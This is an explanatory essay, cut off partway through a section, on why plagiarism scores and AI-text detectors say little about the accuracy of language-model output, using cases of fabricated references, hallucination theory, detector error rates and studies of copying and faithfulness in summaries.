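# Why originality checks say little about whether AI output is accurate, and which cheap checks say more

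## How to tell whether a check tracks accuracy

A language model learns from a large body of text to predict which words come next, and it produces its answers word by word. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on language models, and people use them to draft school essays, business reports, news items and scientific papers. Language models sometimes present false or unsupported statements as fact, and researchers call these statements hallucinations.

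Checking every claim in a text is slow, so readers, teachers, editors and companies often rely on signs they can check quickly, such as a low score from plagiarism software, smooth prose, a confident tone or a list of references. Each of these is a proxy, meaning something easy to observe that people use in place of what they want to know, which here is mostly whether the text is accurate. A proxy helps with that only if it differs between accurate and inaccurate text, and we can measure whether it does.

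### An article that came through two software checks

*An expert criticism on post-publication peer review platforms*, an article by nine authors, appeared in the *DARU Journal of Pharmaceutical Sciences* on November 13, 2025. It is about websites where scientists comment on published papers, PubPeer in particular, and it reads smoothly enough. The abstract calls for "a thoughtful strategy that integrates technological advancements", and the body says such sites "can blur the line between constructive feedback and destructive attack". The reference for that sentence in the body, which the polemical blog For Better Science (2025) reproduced, cites a 2019 *Nature* article by Ivan Oransky, a cofounder of the news site Retraction Watch, that does not exist.

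According to Retraction Watch's *Springer Nature flags paper with fabricated reference to article* (2025), five of the flagged paper's 17 references do not appear to exist, and three others have wrong links or DOIs, the permanent identifiers publishers give to articles. The DOI given for a supposed paper by the Stanford researcher John Ioannidis leads to a study of bone death in rabbits' hips.

Mohammad Abdollahi, the journal's editor-in-chief and the article's last author, told Retraction Watch that the journal uses two programs to detect plagiarism and AI-generated text, and that both "have been negative for this article". Abdollahi is an interested party, and Retraction Watch does not name the programs or give their scores. The plagiarism result is easy to believe, since new text has nothing to match in a database. Abdollahi added that two of the authors had used ChatGPT to check the references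 for mistakes. The authors also acknowledged using an AI tool for some language editing. Nobody has established how the false references got in. The journal had still not updated the article a year later, according to Retraction Watch's *A year later, Springer Nature journal hasn’t updated article with fake reference* (2026).

Even careful people can miss invented references. Maxim Topaz, who studies medical AI at Columbia University, described a near miss to Lin Zichen (林姿辰, 2026) in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*, a Chinese newspaper interview. Topaz had polished a commentary with a chatbot and, knowing about hallucinations, had gone through all the citations. A journal editor then queried one that the chatbot had added and Topaz had missed. Topaz said such references follow the right format, name real and well-known researchers, fit the topic and carry sensible dates, which gets them past a first look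 and often past peer review. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) found a sharp rise in non-existent references after language models came into wide use.

### Why false sentences read like true ones

During pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to give high probability to text like the text it has processed. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes what a model can learn well this way from what it cannot. Models rarely misspell, because spelling follows patterns that recur throughout the text. But no pattern predicts a particular person's birthday, so if the training text doesn't include the date, the model can still learn how birthdays are written and may produce a date in that form.

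Kalai and colleagues tried this with Kalai's own birthday. In May 2025 they asked DeepSeek-V3, a language model, for the date three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It answered July 3, June 15 and January 1, but his birthday is in autumn. They also asked three chatbots, without web search, for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. Each gave a different title and a year, all of them wrong. The titles were plausible; ChatGPT's was "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning".

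There is a theorem behind the examples. Suppose someone uses the model as a sorter: the input is a half-and-half mix of valid statements and random errors, and the sorter accepts a statement if the model's own probability for it exceeds a certain threshold. Kalai and colleagues prove that, roughly,

share of errors in the text the model generates ≥ 2 × share of statements it sorts wrongly.

The exact version subtracts two correction terms. One is the ratio of valid statements to possible errors, which is tiny for birthdays because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The other measures how far the model's probabilities are off overall, and Kalai and colleagues argue that it is small after pretraining. Their rule of thumb for facts without a pattern is that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model fresh from pretraining should hallucinate on at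 least 20% of birthdays. This holds even if every sentence in the training text is true, and it doesn't depend on the model writing one word at a time.

Correct spelling and correct dates come from different things in the training text, so a model can spell almost perfectly and still get many dates wrong. Later training removes some of the errors, although the usual tests reward a guess over an admission of ignorance. Developers also often train models against reward models, which are programs that score answers as a stand-in for human judgement. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) describes these as imperfect proxies for truthfulness, and training against an imperfect proxy can favour answers that merely sound plausible. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a proof by Xu and colleagues that every language model hallucinates on some inputs, though the proof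 does not establish how common the errors are on the questions people actually ask.

### Originality, authorship, faithfulness and accuracy

A text is original if its wording does not match earlier text, and human-authored if a person wrote it. It is faithful if it agrees with the source it had to work from, whether or not that source is right. A claim is factually accurate if it agrees with the facts. People confuse these properties and easily mistake a good result on one for a good result on another.

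A summary can easily be faithful to its source or accurate without being both. Pesaranghader and Li (2026), in *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models*, use the example of a model that gives the Bank of Canada's interest rate as 4.25% when the latest figure is 5.00%. If the model took its figure from an old bulletin that a user had asked it to summarise, the summary is faithful but inaccurate. Had it written 5.00%, from some newer text in its training, the summary would have been accurate but would have misreported the bulletin. In both cases the sentence could be original or copied, and either a person or a machine could have written it.

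The distinction affects how much work a check takes. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. Anyone can catch that error by looking at the question. To catch a wrong birthday, someone has to find a source outside the conversation.

People tend to confuse the qualities they are judging even when a form has a separate box for each. In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) had three communication researchers evaluate answers from four chatbots over three rounds. The evaluators mixed up correctness with depth, and relevance with consistency. They tended to favour long answers with many references, including some answers whose references were poor. One question asked about changes in a UNESCO charter on AI education that does not exist. Google's Gemini correctly said there was no such charter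 but then listed changes anyway, and none of the evaluators reported a problem. Three evaluators are too few to show how common such confusion is, but these three were academics who knew the purpose of the experiment.

Trustworthiness involves more than factual reliability. An answer about a medicine can give the correct dose and make no false statements, yet leave out a dangerous interaction. A model can also reach a correct conclusion through bad reasoning. In an example from Pesaranghader and Li, a model rightly recommends rejecting a mortgage application, but its reason is that the applicant's ratio exceeds 0.7, when the limit in the guidelines is 0.6. The same reasoning would give the wrong answer for an applicant at 0.65. Omissions and bad reasoning matter a good deal, but researchers have tested most checks against factual reliability, so that is the basis for comparing the checks.

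### A worked test on 1,000 answers

The DARU article on its own proves little against plagiarism software, because every check misses some errors and a good one might have missed these. Judging a check requires two rates: how often it flags wrong answers, and how often it flags right ones. To measure them, somebody has to take a batch of answers and use a slower method to find out which are wrong.

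Suppose a batch of 1,000 answers contains 100 wrong ones. The base rate, which is the share of outputs that are wrong before any check, is then 10%. Check A flags 80% of the wrong answers and 20% of the right ones. That is 80 wrong answers and 180 right ones, so 31% of the 260 flagged answers are wrong. Of the 740 answers that Check A passes, 20 are wrong, so keeping only those 740 cuts the share of errors from 10% to 2.7%.

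Check B flags 10% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones. Out of 1,000 answers, 100 of them wrong, it flags 10 wrong answers and 90 right ones. It passes the other 900, of which 90 are wrong. That 10% error rate is the same as the base rate, so a reader learns no more from a pass than if the check had flagged answers at random.

Two true figures can make Check B look good even though it is useless. The first is that 90% of the answers it passes are right. The second is the number of answers, out of 1,000, that it classifies correctly. Check B gets 820, while Check A gets 800 (80 wrong answers flagged and 720 right answers passed). Check B scores higher because most answers are right and it flags few answers of any kind. A check that flagged nothing would score 900.

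A better summary is discrimination, which is how well a score ranks correct outputs above wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a random wrong output gets a worse score than a random correct one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect ranking.

For Check A, draw one wrong and one right answer at random. The check ranks the pair correctly if it flags the wrong answer and passes the right one, which happens with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. It ties them if it flags both (0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16) or passes both (0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16), so ties have probability 0.32 and contribute half of that. The AUROC is 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.8. For Check B, the correct ranking has probability 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. Ties have probability 0.01 + 0.81 = 0.82 and contribute 0.41, so the AUROC is 0.5. For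 any check that only flags or passes, the sum simplifies to

AUROC = (1 + share of wrong answers flagged − share of right answers flagged) / 2.

Many checks give a graded score instead, such as a percentage, and the user chooses the cutoff. AUROC summarizes a check's performance across all possible cutoffs. This is convenient for comparing checks, but it doesn't show how well a check does at the cutoff a user has picked.

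Discrimination differs from calibration, which is how closely stated confidence matches the share of answers that are correct. In Pesaranghader and Li's example, answers with 80% confidence should be right 80% of the time. If a model gave each of the 1,000 answers 90% confidence, it would be perfectly calibrated, since 900 of them are right, but its AUROC would be 0.5 because it ranks no answer above any other.

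AUROC also leaves out the base rate. Suppose only 1% of the answers are wrong and both checks keep the same two rates as before:

| | Wrong answers flagged | Right answers flagged | Wrong answers among flags | Wrong answers among passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check A, 10% wrong | 80 of 100 | 180 of 900 | 31% | 2.7% |
| Check B, 10% wrong | 10 of 100 | 90 of 900 | 10% | 10% |
| Check A, 1% wrong | 8 of 10 | 198 of 990 | 3.9% | 0.25% |
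| Check B, 1% wrong | 1 of 10 | 99 of 990 | 1% | 1% |

Check A still has an AUROC of 0.8, and very few of the answers it passes are now wrong. But someone following up its flags reads about three answers for each error found when 10% of answers are wrong, and about 26 when 1% are. Check B is still useless. Its sellers could now say that 99% of what it passes is right, but only because 99% of all answers are right. If half of all answers were wrong, 20% of what Check A passes would be wrong, and few editors would accept that.

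The assumption that the two rates stay the same is doubtful outside an example. A check that catches invented references may miss a misquotation from a real one, so its rates depend on which errors a batch contains. A result from one set of questions applies to another only to the extent that the errors are similar.

Topaz ran into the base-rate problem on a large scale in an audit of references in biomedical papers. Topaz told Lin that the team had more than 97 million references to check, and nearly all of them were real. Even a very low false-alarm rate would have left the invented references hidden among false alarms. One false alarm per thousand real references would have produced about 97,000 of them. Topaz called this the hardest technical problem of the project. To address it, the team ran the references through several stages of checking, one of which used a language model, and had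 independent human reviewers verify the results.

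## What plagiarism scores and AI-text detectors measure

The DARU article passed both a plagiarism check and an AI-text check. Plagiarism software measures how much of a text's wording also appears in a database of earlier texts and reports this as a similarity score. An AI-text detector estimates whether a machine wrote the text. Neither compares the text's claims with the facts, though either could still be a useful proxy for accuracy.

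### How software turns matching words into a percentage

Software can easily find an exact copy of a whole document, but finding one copied passage in a long essay is harder because every part of the essay has to be compared with every part of a huge database. *Winnowing* (Schleimer, Wilkerson and Aiken, 2003) describes an efficient way to do this and reports on its use in MOSS, a plagiarism service mainly for programming assignments. Commercial checkers for essays and articles may differ in the details.

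The software first removes differences that don't matter, such as capital letters and punctuation. It then cuts the text into overlapping sequences of a fixed length, k. Schleimer and colleagues cut by characters, but the method works the same way with words. If k is three words, the 12-word sentence "The trial found that the drug reduced deaths in patients over sixty" produces 10 sequences, starting with "the trial found" and "trial found that".

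Next, a formula called a hash function turns each sequence into a number. The same sequence always gives the same number, and different sequences almost always give different ones. The numbers don't reflect meaning, so those for "the drug reduced" and "the drug lowered" are no closer than the numbers for unrelated phrases.

Storing all these numbers would take more space than the documents themselves, so the software keeps a sample. Winnowing slides a window of w consecutive numbers along the text and keeps the smallest number in each window. Neighbouring windows often have the same smallest number, so on random data the method keeps only about 2/(w + 1) of the numbers, or 40% with w = 4. Because it keeps a number from every window, two texts that share a run of at least w + k − 1 words, here 6, always share at least one stored number. The method deliberately ignores shared runs shorter than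 k words, since otherwise every English text would match every other on the word "the".

Now suppose someone copies the sentence but changes "reduced" to "increased". With made-up hash numbers and w = 4, winnowing keeps the numbers in bold:

| Sequence in the original | Number | Sequence in the altered copy | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| the trial found | 62 | the trial found | 62 |
| trial found that | **35** | trial found that | **35** |
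| found that the | 81 | found that the | 81 |
| that the drug | 47 | that the drug | 47 |
| the drug reduced | **19** | the drug increased | 66 |
| drug reduced deaths | 74 | drug increased deaths | **12** |
| reduced deaths in | 56 | increased deaths in | 71 |
| deaths in patients | **28** | deaths in patients | **28** |
| in patients over | 90 | in patients over | 90 |
| patients over sixty | 43 | patients over sixty | 43 |

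The two sentences share the stored numbers 35 and 28, so the software finds the match. Overall, 7 of the 10 sequences are the same.

The last step is to calculate the percentage. Many publishers use Turnitin's checker, iThenticate, through Crossref, a membership organisation for publishers. According to Crossref's *Understanding your Similarity Report*, the score is the number of matching words divided by the total. In the altered copy, every word except "increased" belongs to a matching sequence, so the score is 92% (11 of 12 words), even though the sentence now reports the opposite of what the trial found.

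An accurate paraphrase can have a plagiarism score of 0%. For example, "Fewer people above the age of 60 died if they took the medicine" gives the result correctly and shares no three-word sequence with the original. Changing "Fewer" to "More" makes the sentence false, but it still scores 0%.

The score also depends on the settings. Editors can exclude small matches. Scholastica, a company that sells software to journals, says on its blog that this means matches of eight words or fewer by default. The altered copy matches the original in one stretch of six words and another of five. If the software counts these as separate matches, excluding small matches cuts the score from 92% to 0%, while a word-for-word copy stays at 100%. Editors can also exclude abstracts, methods sections, preprints or entire websites.

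### What editors and teachers make of the score

The companies that provide similarity scores are fairly cautious about what they mean. Turnitin calls its number "a Similarity score, not a plagiarism score" and gives no acceptable level, because properly cited quotations, bibliographies and common phrases all count as matches. Crossref tells publishers not to set a score above which they reject manuscripts automatically. Both warnings are about using the score to judge plagiarism, and it is even less suited to judging accuracy. Crossref is less careful in *Similarity Check*, a leaflet for publishers, which presents the report as "evidence of trust for readers". In context that means trust that the work is original, but a reader could easily think it also means trust that the work is accurate.

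Springer Nature, which publishes the DARU journal, gave its editors rough thresholds in its guide *Using Crossref Similarity Check* (2018). The guide recommends looking at the match with each source before the overall score. For a document of about 5,000 words, a match of 1% to 5% with one source is generally no sign of plagiarism, one above 10% deserves a quick look, and one above 20% deserves a careful check. According to the guide, iThenticate cannot find paraphrased text, compare figures or tables, or match a text with its translation.

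Some other journals have treated 10% similarity as unacceptable, according to *Upgrading instructions for authors of scholarly journals* (2014). Most journals don't publish a threshold. In *How do oncology journals approach plagiarism*, Goldberg, Snijdewind and colleagues (2025) checked the websites of 241 cancer journals and found that 207 named a method for checking submissions. Of the 224 that mentioned plagiarism, only one gave an amount of copied text that would lead to further review. Goldberg and colleagues suggest that journals may leave out a threshold to stop authors from tailoring their text to fall just under it, or because they leave the decision to editors.

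Teachers often rely on the percentage more than they should. In The Markup's *Plagiarism Detection Tools Offer a False Sense of Accuracy*, history professor Katherine Pickering Antonova says that when she first tried such software, the results suggested that most of her students had copied parts of their essays. She later realized it was "just flagging matching text". The Markup also ran a political science paper by Claudine Gay, the former president of Harvard, through Grammarly's checker, which matched the words "The estimated coefficients and standard errors from the" with an article about diabetes in Bali. Teachers who don't have time to check dozens of such matches can be tempted to grade by the overall percentage.

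### Studies that measured originality and reliability together

The best evidence on whether originality scores track accuracy comes from studies that measured both on the same texts. Few such studies exist, and most are small.

For *Comparing scientific abstracts generated by ChatGPT to real abstracts* (2023), Gao, Howard and colleagues took the titles of 50 new papers from five leading medical journals and, in December 2022, asked ChatGPT to write an abstract for each. ChatGPT could not browse the internet and its training data ended in September 2021, so it had to invent the results. The invented patient numbers were plausible, large for common diseases and small for rare ones, much as in the real abstracts. On the plagiarism checker iThenticate, the median score was 27 for the invented abstracts and 100 for the real ones.

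An editor who took low similarity as a good sign would have preferred the invented abstracts. The comparison is limited, though, because the real abstracts were already published and each could match its own copy in the database. Before publication, they might have scored low too. Treating low similarity as a warning of invention would separate these two sets very well, but it would also flag honest new manuscripts. A fairer test would use only new texts.

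In *Assessing the Reproducibility of the Structured Abstracts Generated by ChatGPT and Bard*, Kim, Yang and colleagues (2024) gave ChatGPT and Google's Bard the titles of 60 papers on spine surgery. ChatGPT produced 60 abstracts and Bard produced 54, declining the other six. The mean similarity score was 20.7% for ChatGPT and 32.1% for Bard. Kim and colleagues counted a score of 15% or more as plagiarism, which applied to 75% of ChatGPT's abstracts and 94% of Bard's.

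They also judged the conclusions to be consistent in 39 of ChatGPT's 60 abstracts (65%) and 36 of Bard's 54 (67%). One chatbot's wording overlapped with earlier text about 50% more than the other's, but their conclusions were consistent about equally often, so choosing between them by similarity score would not have helped someone get more consistent conclusions. Because this compares group averages, it can't show whether abstracts with higher similarity scores within each group were more reliable.

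A paper with a low plagiarism score can also have very poor references. For *High Rates of Fabricated and Inaccurate References in ChatGPT-Generated Medical Content* (2023), Bhattacharyya, Miller and colleagues had ChatGPT-3.5 write 30 short medical papers in April 2023, each with at least three references. The papers' average plagiarism score was 5% on Originality.AI, a commercial program that checks for both plagiarism and AI writing. Two researchers then searched for all 115 references in Medline, Google Scholar and a directory of open-access journals. Of these, 54 (47%) did not exist, 53 (46%) existed but contained errors, and only 8 (7%) were real and correct.

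Bhattacharyya and colleagues did not check the body text, so the 7% doesn't measure how many claims were accurate. A paragraph can be right about a disease and cite an invented paper for it. The study shows that papers can be nearly free of copied text and still have reference lists that are mostly wrong. It had no comparison group of human authors, so it can't show whether better papers would have scored differently.

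*The role of large language models in the writing of surgical reviews* (DeTemple, Störzer and colleagues, 2026) compared four surgeons in training with ten AI text generators. Each wrote a short review, with references, comparing two kinds of liver surgery. The plagiarism checker PlagScan found 6.4% matching text in the surgeons' reviews and 7.6% in the AI ones. All of the surgeons' references were in PubMed, the main index of medical papers, but only 46% of the AI references were. Three experienced liver surgeons, who did not know who had written each review, rated the surgeons' content as more valid, at 1.8 against 2.6 on a scale where 1 is best.

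The paper covers only 14 texts on a single topic. It came out in July 2026, but the tools it tested date from around 2023 and include GPT-3.5, so the 46% can't be used to judge current models. The two groups differed greatly in whether their references could be found, but by only about one percentage point in similarity. The similarity result may hold up better for newer models, because plagiarism software compares strings of words in the same way whichever model produced them.

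A text can also fail on originality and do well on references. Hussaini, Astley and colleagues (2026), in *Can I Do Better Than AI*, compared a medical student's essay on preventing breast cancer with one that ChatGPT-4o wrote from twelve detailed prompts. Turnitin gave the student's essay a similarity score of 26% and the chatbot's 46%, which would raise questions at many universities. All 42 of the chatbot's references were correct. One essay can't establish a pattern, but it shows that high similarity doesn't have to come with unreliable references. Similarity may reflect the material the model was given, and overlap with a trusted source can even be a good sign. Wang, Bhandary and colleagues (2024), in *Using GPT-4 to write a scientific review article*, got a score of 34% when they supplied the source papers and 10% when they didn't, though they did not measure accuracy.

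Newly worded text can also repeat an old mistake. Maupin, Suchak and colleagues (2025), in *Dramatic increases in redundant publications in the Generative AI era*, found that redundant papers rewritten by language models scored below the levels at which plagiarism software normally prompts a closer look. A redundant paper here is one that repeats an analysis others have already published from the same data. Among papers based on one large US health survey, they counted 12 redundant papers from 2022 and 198 from 2024.

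Maupin and colleagues give the example of vitamin D and depression. Three papers used the survey to report that people with low vitamin D in their blood were more likely to be depressed. When Diaz-Amaya and colleagues analyzed the survey and accounted for diet quality and whether people could reliably get enough food, the association disappeared. A poor diet could plausibly lead to both low vitamin D and low mood, in which case the vitamin itself might have nothing to do with the depression. Maupin and colleagues regard the three simpler papers as unsound, yet those papers have 30 citations in total, while the more careful one has 2.

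Maupin and colleagues don't show that a language model wrote any of the three papers, but the problem would be the same if one had. A similarity score can detect sentences that two papers share, but it stays low if the papers make the same mistake in different words. A reader who counts papers, or a language model trained on them, is also exposed to the mistake more often than to the correction.

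### How AI-text detectors work and how often they are wrong

Developers typically build an AI-text detector by training a program on text by people and text by language models until it can tell the two apart. The program gives each new text a score, often between 0 for human and 1 for AI, and a cutoff turns the score into a label. Pangram, a leading commercial detector, scores a text in segments and combines the results into an overall label, according to *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025). Pangram's competitor GPTZero labels a text "AI", "Mixed" or "Human" and adds a confidence level.

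AI-text detectors work from patterns in the wording. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) looked for features of scientific abstracts that correlated with high scores from Pangram and GPTZero. Scores tended to be higher for abstracts with many long words and many words from a standard list of academic vocabulary, and lower for abstracts with many numbers and symbols. The correlations were moderate, around 0.3, and don't prove that the detectors use these features. Long academic words can appear just as easily in false sentences as in true ones.

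AI-text detectors have improved a lot, and the best ones now rarely flag ordinary English text by human writers as AI. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, tested detectors on 9,687 English documents written by people. Pangram 4.1 flagged none, and Gemini 4 Carbon, a general-purpose Google model given only a prompt and the document, flagged one. Each caught 97% of the documents written entirely by AI. The newer general-purpose models can also be far cheaper. Checking 1,000 documents cost $27 with OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, compared with $376 with Pangram at its standard price.

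One of the paper's authors works for Pangram, but other researchers have reported similar results. *Synthetic Sources* (2026) found that Pangram and GPTZero flagged every AI text in its sample and none of the 200 human texts. With only 200 human texts, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 1.5%. When *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) compared seven detectors, Pangram came first and GPTZero second. Originality.ai caught more AI text but also flagged more human text.

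How often a detector mistakes human writing for AI output can depend a lot on the detector and the language. *AI Text Detectors and the Misclassification of Slightly Polished Arabic Text* (2025) measured false-alarm rates of 8% for Originality.AI and 38% for ZeroGPT on human-written Arabic articles. In the study by Kim and colleagues, ZeroGPT also wrongly flagged 13 of the 60 human-written abstracts.

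The false-alarm rate also depends on which results a user counts as a flag. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found very few false alarms when only an "AI" label from GPTZero counted. The rate rose about tenfold when "Mixed" labels and lower confidence levels counted as well. Even good detectors sometimes disagree. In the newspaper study, GPTZero and Pangram agreed on 88% of 1,000 articles, and in most of the rest, Pangram labeled the article AI and GPTZero labeled it human.

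Recent text is harder to interpret, because nobody knows for certain who wrote it. Karr and colleagues ran 642 published abstracts through Pangram and GPTZero. Neither program flagged any abstracts from 2013 to 2015, before chatbots existed. Pangram flagged 15% of those from 2023 to 2025, and GPTZero flagged 9%. The companies advertise false-alarm rates below 1%, so either the detectors raise more false alarms on recent abstracts or a fair number of the authors used AI. Pangram flagged 2% of recent abstracts in chemistry and 27% in theology. Theologians may use chatbots more, or their long words may look more like a chatbot's, but the study can't show which explanation is right.

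Detectors can also flag human research that a language model has only lightly edited. Karr and colleagues had a model improve the prose of each abstract, giving it only the abstract to work from. Detectors flagged 38% to 80% of the edited versions, depending on the detector and the period. The model did rewrite the sentences, so these flags are correct if they are read as signs of AI wording. But a reader who takes a flag to mean that a machine made up the research would be wrong, since the research came from people.

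### Why authorship is a poor guide to accuracy

Originality.AI correctly gave all 30 papers from Bhattacharyya and colleagues an AI score of 100%. The share of invented references in those papers ranged from 10% in immunology to 75% in pulmonology. Each field had only 9 to 14 references, so the exact percentages are unreliable, but the fields differed by more than chance would easily explain. Because every paper got the same detector score, the score's AUROC for predicting invented references is exactly 0.5.

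If readers already know that a language model wrote a text, an AI-text detector can only confirm that. Even a perfect detector cannot help them decide which of ten chatbot answers to believe.

A detector can be of some use with a mix of human and AI texts. In the study by DeTemple and colleagues, a perfect detector would have separated a group whose references were all in PubMed from a group where fewer than half were. The detector that Gao and colleagues used, an early one built for GPT-2, ranked invented abstracts above real ones with an AUROC of 0.94. This is weak evidence that detectors find false text, because every machine-written abstract in the experiment was invented and every human-written one described a published study. If some of the machine's abstracts had been faithful summaries of real papers, the detector would presumably have flagged those as well.

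The value of a flag depends on how much less reliable the AI texts being checked are than the human ones. Invented references have become more common as AI-assisted writing has spread, so it's reasonable to check a flagged paper's references first. But this difference in reliability changes with the model and how people use it. In Hussaini and colleagues' comparison, a teacher who checked the chatbot's essay because of a flag would have found 42 correct references.

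Desai and colleagues distinguish who wrote a text's prose from who supplied its ideas, meaning who decided what to say. This helps explain why detectors can miss errors. Suppose a student asks a chatbot about a treaty, gets a wrong date, and writes it up in the student's own words. A detector that labels the prose human is correct, but the date is still wrong. Or suppose a scientist writes a sound abstract and has a chatbot improve the English. The prose may now count as AI, but the findings are still sound, provided the chatbot changed nothing of substance.

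Some detectors now also try to identify where the ideas came from. On the full set of documents in the study by Desai and colleagues, three general models identified the source of the ideas correctly 89% to 90% of the time. This is impressive, but knowing where an idea came from doesn't tell you whether it's true, since people have wrong ideas too. If the AI detector was right about the DARU article, people wrote it, including its false references.

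Readers may also judge a text differently because of who they think wrote it. The three liver surgeons in DeTemple and colleagues' study graded each review and guessed its author. They guessed correctly 79% of the time, though all three thought a person had written the GPT-4 review. On a scale where 1 is the best grade, reviews that at least one surgeon thought were human-written averaged 1.96, and reviews that all three recognised as AI averaged 2.80.

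The reviews themselves differed between the two groups, so this result doesn't establish a penalty for AI authorship. The group that passed as human included the four reviews written by surgeons, and 67% of its references were in PubMed, against 48% in the other group. The surgeons rating a review may have marked it down because they thought it was AI, or they may have thought it was AI because its references were bad. To find out, someone would have to show the same review to different readers, with an "AI-generated" label for only some of them.

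A label that gives only the origin of a text would help readers judge accuracy only if it lowered their belief in false statements more than in true ones. Suppose readers without a label believe 70% of the true statements in a text and 40% of the false ones. If the label makes them more suspicious of everything, and these figures fall to 60% and 30%, they accept fewer falsehoods but also reject more truths. The gap is still 30 points, so they are no better at telling true statements from false ones. There is little reason to expect the label to widen that gap, since it doesn't indicate which statements are wrong.

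### When no match is the warning

Plagiarism software has one good use in finding false statements, which is to flag invented references, but many editors set it to ignore the bibliography. A real reference has usually appeared before, on the publisher's website or in other papers' bibliographies, so it ought to match something in the database, while an invented one may not. Langara EdTech, which advises teachers at Langara College in Canada on technology, therefore recommends keeping quotations and the bibliography in the Turnitin report and investigating any quotation or reference that matches nothing.

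In a bibliography, matching text is reassuring and original text is suspicious, which reverses the usual reading of the score. Editors often exclude the bibliography because correct references raise the similarity score without being plagiarism, and Springer Nature's guide lists them among the false positives. But this also removes the one place where the software's database can help show whether a statement is true. Checking the references for matches costs almost nothing for a school or journal that already produces these reports.

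A reference that Turnitin doesn't match may still be real. NCCU Library's *Turnitin Instructor Guide*, from a university in Taiwan, cautions that Turnitin may miss parts of a bibliography and that its databases lack some real sources. An old book or a local report could easily go unmatched, so somebody still has to look for the reference.

A match doesn't prove that a reference is correct, either. One reference in Bhattacharyya and colleagues' study had the right authors, title and journal but the wrong year, volume, page numbers and PubMed number, so most of its words would match. Even if the method caught all 54 invented references in that study, it could miss the 53 real ones with errors, and so find only about half of the 107 faulty references. Invented references can also match in part, since they often contain the names of real researchers and journals. Once an invented reference is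 published, as those in the DARU article were, it may enter the database, and the next paper to copy it will then show a match.

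## When copied wording is a good sign

Matching text can be reassuring outside the bibliography too. People often ask a language model to summarize a document or answer questions from one, and the output should then agree with that document. A sentence copied from the document is less likely to misstate it than a reworded one, yet plagiarism software would score the copied sentence worse.

### Rewording and faithfulness in summaries

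Researchers studying automatic summaries noticed this before chatbots became popular. In *FEQA*, Durmus, He and Diab (2020) had people judge sentences from five summarization systems and found more unfaithful sentences where the summaries shared fewer words with the source article. But systems that reword more can also differ in other ways, so a better test is to vary how much a single system rewords.

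Dreyer, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Tradeoff Between Abstractiveness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, did this with BART, an early language model. They used four versions of it, which differed in the news summaries they had learned from or in how much of the articles they read. As BART wrote, a program lowered the probability of a summary for each fragment it copied from the article, multiplying it by

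2^(−(fragment length)² / h²).

With h = 2, copying a two-word fragment halves the summary's probability, and copying a four-word fragment cuts it to a sixteenth. This pushes the model towards new wording. Dividing by the same factor, instead of multiplying by it, rewards copying.

Dreyer and colleagues tried 17 settings and collected human judgements on 600 summaries for each, or 10,200 in total. For each summary, three crowd workers saw one random sentence beside the most similar parts of the article and judged whether the two were consistent. This measures faithfulness, or agreement with the article, though Dreyer and colleagues call it factuality. The table gives the two extreme settings for each version of BART. Original wording is 0% for a pure copy and approaches 100% as the overlap with the article disappears.

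| Summaries BART learned from | Original wording, most copying | Faithful | Original wording, most rewording | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN and Daily Mail | 9.7% | 94.8% | 70.8% | 76.7% |
| Multi-News, 800 words of input | 26.8% | 82.2% | 76.2% | 53.5% |
| Multi-News, 500 words of input | 33.6% | 73.5% | 79.7% | 46.5% |
| BBC | 55.8% | 53.7% | 88.3% | 40.7% |

In all four versions, faithfulness fell with every step towards more original wording. One article was about a panda cub at the National Zoo in Washington that made its public debut by live stream on a Wednesday. The two summaries closest to the article's wording got this right, but the third, with the most original wording, reported that the cub was born that Wednesday and that the birth was live-streamed.

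Original wording explains only part of the difference between versions. At 50% original wording, faithfulness on the trend lines is 84% for the CNN and Daily Mail version and 57% for the BBC one. Durmus and colleagues tested systems trained on CNN and Daily Mail summaries, and these differed in a similar way. One scored 95% for faithfulness although 39% of its three-word sequences were new, while another scored 70% with only 13% new. So a reader comparing two systems can't assume that the one that copies more is more faithful.

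These results come from old models, and better models can reword with fewer mistakes. *UniSumEval* (2024) had people check summaries from nine models, including BART. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 2.1 scored 96% to 97% for faithfulness, while BART scored 84%. For the three stronger models, original wording had no statistical relationship with faithfulness, though a weak one would be hard to detect with so few errors. Still, I don't expect copying to be much of a sign of faithfulness in summaries from today's best models, which are far stronger than those three.

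Smaller models still seem to benefit from copying. In *BLooP*, Iyer and Caragea (2026) tested a method that encourages copying on three open models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. After the model writes a word that occurs in the source, the method raises the score of the words that follow it there. If the source contains "setting a good example" and the model has just written "good", then "example" gets a bonus. For Llama 3.1 8B, the bonus multiplies the word's odds by about 20. Human judges found the resulting summaries significantly more faithful and no less readable. Because the study compared the same models with and without the bonus, it is good evidence that the extra copying caused the improvement.

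### Measuring how much an answer copies

Many current systems first search for documents and then have a language model answer from them. Long, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations*, measure the copying in such answers with two formulas from earlier work on news summaries:

copy coverage = sum of fragment lengths / length of the answer

copy density = sum of squared fragment lengths / length of the answer

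A program finds the fragments by going through the answer from the start and, at each point, taking the longest run of words that also appears in the document. A single matching word counts as a fragment. Coverage is the share of the answer's words that lie inside copied fragments. Density gives extra weight to long fragments, because one ten-word fragment adds 100 to the sum, while ten one-word fragments add only 10.

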